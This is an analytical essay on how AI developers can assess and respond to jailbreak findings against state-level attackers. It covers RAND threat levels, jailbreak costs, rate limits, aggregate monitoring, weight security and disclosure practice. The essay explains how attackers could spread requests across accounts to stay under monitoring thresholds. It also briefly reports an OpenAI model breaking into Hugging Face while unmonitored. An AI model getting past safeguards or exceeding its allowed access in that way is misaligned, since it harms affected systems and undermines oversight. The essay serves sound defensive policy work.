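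Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a security standard for misuse that does not extend to state adversaries. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the standard builds on the second of RAND's five levels and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state actors".

The gap is common across the industry. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that company frameworks mostly focus on whether a model would help unskilled attackers. They generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. The Forum suggests that such attackers may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms. The point about norms is weak for an intelligence service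 that is already breaking into foreign networks.

### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) defined the levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to stop attackers from stealing a model's files.

| Level | Type of attack | Roughly equivalent to | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
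| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading hacking institutions, such as state services | 100 people with varied skills for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people for years, with skills ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion |

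Each security level should stop most attacks from the matching level of attacker. Level-four security, which Anthropic recommends to the industry for its most serious thresholds, should therefore withstand a leading state's routine operations but not necessarily its top-priority ones. The same state can be a level-four or level-five attacker, depending on how much it wants a particular model. The reviews that reportedly placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three presumably used this scale.

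The levels describe theft, but their budgets are also useful for grading jailbreaks. A level-one attacker could afford a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI said cost $58 on average. The 3,700 hours spent in Anthropic's public contest would occupy ten people for about two months, which is a level-three effort. The service in the Model M example has $1 million a year, which is also only a level-three budget. Its 37% chance of holding a universal jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to what a state could do if it made the model a top priority.

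### Five decisions after a finding

The company should first determine whether a jailbreak gives attackers any capability they don't already have, because one that doesn't gives little reason to change the threat model. It could assume a new capability until tests show otherwise, since the finder's examples may be too easy to reveal what the model can do, as Amazon's were. But many jailbreaks unlock nothing that a free model wouldn't provide, and a company that treats them all as dangerous will have fewer staff for the serious ones. It can reduce the uncertainty by giving hard tasks to the jailbroken model, the same model without safeguards, and the best open-weight model. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use models. The company should therefore date any finding that a jailbreak adds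 nothing, and repeat the test when better tools appear.

If there is a gain, the company has to work out whether it is dealing with one flaw or a class of them. A fix for one prompt is quick and rarely affects honest users, but attackers may get around it by changing the wording or the subject. A broader fix stops more variants but also blocks more harmless requests. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The company can test this on its own model by giving the original technique to skilled red-teamers and asking them to produce variants in other subjects.

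Different attackers gain from different findings. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a known poison could help a small terrorist group a great deal and a state with a weapons laboratory hardly at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar distinction, placing a model in the middle of three tiers if it helps novices create known biological threats and in the top tier if it helps experts create highly dangerous new ones. States may still benefit from a model that does what their own experts can do, because it can work faster and attack many targets at once. OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which would be useful even to a state with excellent hackers. A company can keep separate threat models for amateurs and states, so that a finding can change one without changing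 the other.

When someone reports a jailbreak, the company has to decide who else to assume knows it. If the finder has published the whole method, the company should assume that every interested state knows it. If the report is private, the company could assume that nobody else has the technique, or, more cautiously, that a capable state has had it since the model's release. The cautious assumption is better for investigating, because it takes little effort and the evidence disappears. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so if a report arrives 90 days after release, two-thirds of the traffic that could show earlier use has already been deleted. Each day the company delays, it loses another day of traffic from before the report. For customers, the cautious assumption is much more disruptive, because it could mean suspending features after every report. Anthropic plans to start deploying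 preliminary safeguards immediately only for the most severe jailbreaks, once it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

After the fix, the company can return to its old assumptions or keep some of the new ones. Returning is reasonable if the jailbreak was narrow and the fix blocks variants as well as the original. But in the Model M example, even a fix that removed 90% of universal jailbreaks left the estimate higher than before the discovery. A fix also can't recover what an attacker has already obtained. If a state used the jailbreak to find flaws in a power company's software, the state can exploit them until the power company repairs them, so the AI company may need to warn possible victims.

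A company can look for signs that it decided wrongly.

| Decision | Sign of assuming too little | Sign of assuming too much |
|---|---|---|
| Does the jailbreak add capability? | On harder tasks, it enables attacks that no other available model can manage | Attackers who know it keep using weaker models |
| Is it one flaw or a class? | Variants get past the fix within weeks | The broad fix blocks many harmless requests and few attacks |
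| Which attackers gain? | A state operation turns out to depend on it | State teams in a trial work no faster with it |
| What should the company assume from the day of the report? | Stored traffic shows earlier use | Searches after many such reports find no earlier use |
| What should it assume after the fix? | New testers who know the old technique soon succeed | Such testers keep failing in long searches |

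A company can't run a trial with a hostile state's staff, so it would need stand-ins, such as former government hackers. Signs that the company has assumed too much about a state's capabilities are generally weaker evidence than signs that it has assumed too little, because a careful intelligence service could be using the jailbreak unnoticed. A company that waits for certainty will never relax an assumption. It can instead decide in advance what evidence would be enough, such as 2,000 hours of failed attacks by people who know the old technique.

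### Defences that still work after a jailbreak

If a company assumes that a state has an unpublished universal jailbreak, it can't count on refusal training or classifiers to stop that state. It has to rely on measures that make the jailbreak harder to use, limit what the state can do with it, or detect its use.

OpenAI's framework suggests verifying customers' identities, partly to stop banned users from opening new accounts, and testing how many accounts red-teamers can create undetected. Identity checks are useful, but a state may get past them by forging documents or buying accounts from middlemen, as the companies that copied Claude's answers did. Checks work better for a small group of customers the company knows, but a state that breaks into one of those customers' networks may get a model with fewer safeguards and not need a jailbreak. The company therefore has to consider how well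 its trusted customers protect their accounts.

Access limits reduce how much an attacker can get from each account. Suppose an operation needs 10,000 hacking-related requests to the model, and new accounts can make 100 a day. The state then needs 100 accounts to finish in a day, or more than three months with one account. Both are possible, but using many accounts leaves more traces, and a long operation gives the company more time to notice. The limits also slow down legitimate security researchers.

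Monitoring has to cover groups of accounts as well as single ones. If a service spreads 2,000 suspicious requests over 500 accounts, each account makes only four, and a rule that flags accounts after ten will catch none of them. A company that links accounts by their payment details, timing or targets could see the whole operation. OpenAI lists monitoring aggregate usage among its possible safeguards. It also suggests measuring how quickly staff respond to alerts, because even an accurate alert is of little use if the response comes after the attack.

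Rare attackers are hard to find without also flagging innocent users. Suppose 20 of a company's million accounts belong to a state operation, and the company's monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The monitor will flag 18 state accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about 98% of flagged accounts will be innocent. The company should therefore have people investigate alerts before it bans anyone.

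Staged release gives defenders time to prepare. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A company can add a stage in which selected defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before anyone else has access. If defenders repair a flaw during that stage, a state with a perfect jailbreak can't use the model to exploit it later. This works only for flaws that defenders can find and fix quickly, and it excludes organisations the company doesn't select.

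Protecting the model's files matters because someone who steals them can avoid all of these measures. A state will tend to choose the easiest route, so a company gains little by making a jailbreak cost $100 million if the files can be stolen for $10 million. OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people among its protections for model files. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models guard against malicious insiders with maximum access, including the chief executive. Theft is less attractive to a state that lacks the computing power to run a large model or wants to hide its interest, so a company still needs defences against both jailbreaks and theft.

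### What a state gains over its alternatives

To judge what a state would gain from a jailbreak, a company has to compare its model with the state's own staff and models, and with open-weight models. The best open-weight model gives a useful minimum for what a state can already do, because any state with enough computing power can run it.

Recent estimates put that minimum close to the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Open-weight models may be weaker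 at hacking than at other tasks, or the gap may have narrowed between October and December.

By Epoch AI's estimate, jailbreaking a new closed model gives a state at most six or seven months of hacking advantage over using open-weight models. If the state takes three months to find the jailbreak, three or four months of that advantage remain. Safeguards that only delay a state can therefore remove much of its advantage. The advantage doesn't disappear, because by then the company will probably have released a better model for the state to attack.

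A model's average lag can understate how far behind it is on the hardest tasks. In the British and American government tests, Kimi K3 came much closer to the best American models when attacking a simulated company network than when exploiting flaws in Chrome. A jailbreak of a closed model is therefore most useful to a state attacking well-defended targets.

China may have better alternatives to jailbreaking closed models than you would expect from how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because its companies could give the government models they haven't released. It also has experienced hackers. A state with neither can use the same open-weight models, but may lack people who can turn their output into a working attack. That state might gain more than China from jailbreaking a more capable closed model that does more of the work itself, if it could find a jailbreak.

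The alternatives available to attackers also affect what companies promise. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but it would have to conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This makes sense if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But a company that relied on similar benchmark scores to judge this could overlook the hard tasks for which a state would still want its model.

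### The costs of assuming too much or too little

A company that overestimates attackers mainly harms its own customers. Anthropic made the safety margin around Fable 5's hacking classifiers much larger than in any earlier release, accepting that this would block more harmless work. Some of the people blocked are defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage", and that governments and companies should put advanced models into their hands. If that is right, blocking defenders for six months could leave open flaws that attackers will later find with other tools.

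Monitoring is also expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing work. The system watches for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, so the figure may not apply to monitoring customers, but it shows that close observation can use a large share of a company's computing power. Delaying or withdrawing a model costs even more. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet safety standards, and the government's order in June made Fable 5 unavailable to all customers for 18 days.

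Underestimating an adversary can be worse, because the company may not be monitoring when something goes wrong. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The attacker was an AI model, not a state, but a company that underestimates a state could leave a similar gap in its monitoring.

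The two kinds of cost can be compared even when the estimate of a state's abilities is poor. Let *C* be the yearly cost of an extra defence, including the harm to customers. Let *L* be the expected yearly loss if the state holds a jailbreak, allowing for the chance that it never uses it, and *r* the share of that loss that the defence would prevent. The defence is worth having if the probability *p* that the state holds a jailbreak satisfies

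*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a defence for Model M costs $2 million a year and would prevent half of an expected loss of $50 million. The defence is worth buying if *p* is above 8%. The estimate for Model M was 37%, with a range from below 1% to 87%, so the company should probably buy it despite the uncertainty. If the expected loss were only $5 million, *p* would have to exceed 80%, and the defence would probably not be worth buying. Better information about the state matters most when the threshold is near the middle of the range.

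The losses are much harder to estimate than the costs. They also fall mostly on other people, such as the customers of a hospital or power company that a state attacks. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore defend too little. A company that blocks more requests may also lose customers to one that blocks fewer. Anthropic's argument against acting alone is reasonable up to a point, but each company can use it to justify waiting for the others.

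### Publishing and reporting jailbreaks

Publishing a working method probably helps weak attackers more than strong ones. In the Model M example, a service spending $1 million a year had a 37% chance of holding a universal jailbreak, and one spending $100,000 had a 12% chance. Suppose an amateur had a 1% chance. If a researcher published the full method before any fix, all three would have about a 95% chance. The amateur would gain the most and the better-funded service the least, although that service might do more harm with its smaller gain.

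Some weak attackers do want jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. States with little expertise would also benefit from a published method, and even a capable intelligence service would save time by using one.

If a state already has a jailbreak technique, a private report followed by a quick fix protects against that state as well as publication would, without helping amateurs. The case for publication is stronger when the company ignores the report, because silence keeps the technique from amateurs but lets any state that has it continue using it. Disclosing that the jailbreak exists and how much effort it took to find puts pressure on the company without revealing the method.

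Publication after a fix is less risky, though variants may still work on other companies' models. It also gives analysts much of what they need to judge what states can do, if the finder includes the hours, cost, scope and result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the weakness or a reasonable period has passed, while keeping prompts and harmful answers secret. They also want to let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. Present confidentiality agreements do not make clear whether a finder may tell a second company that its model has the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows this.

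The remaining channels are patchy. Google lets users mark a Gemini answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but neither route has a place to describe the jailbreak. Legal risk may also discourage companies from answering reports, because a written record that they knew of a danger could help people who later sue them.

AI companies could copy an older system from software security. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has accepted reports of flaws, helped the affected companies fix them and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. It still depends on AI companies choosing to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body that would also grade jailbreaks and publish how often they occur, how serious they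 are and how long each company takes to fix them. Those figures would help an analyst more than a few famous cases because they would include ordinary cases too.

AI companies already share some findings with each other, which matters because one technique may work on several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for figures on how much the members use it.

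Companies also tell governments more than they tell the public. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them, and give the government its misuse reports before publishing them. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for software flaws, created under an executive order of 2 June 2026. OpenAI reports serious safety incidents to authorities when it concludes that the law requires this, and considers reporting others voluntarily.

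Governments can warn possible victims and combine reports from several companies with secret intelligence. But an agency that learns of a jailbreak before it is fixed could also use it, just as intelligence services use software flaws that they haven't reported. A company could reduce this risk by immediately telling the government only which model is affected and how serious the jailbreak is, then sharing the full method after fixing the weakness. That would work less well in an emergency, when officials might need the details to recognise an attack already under way.
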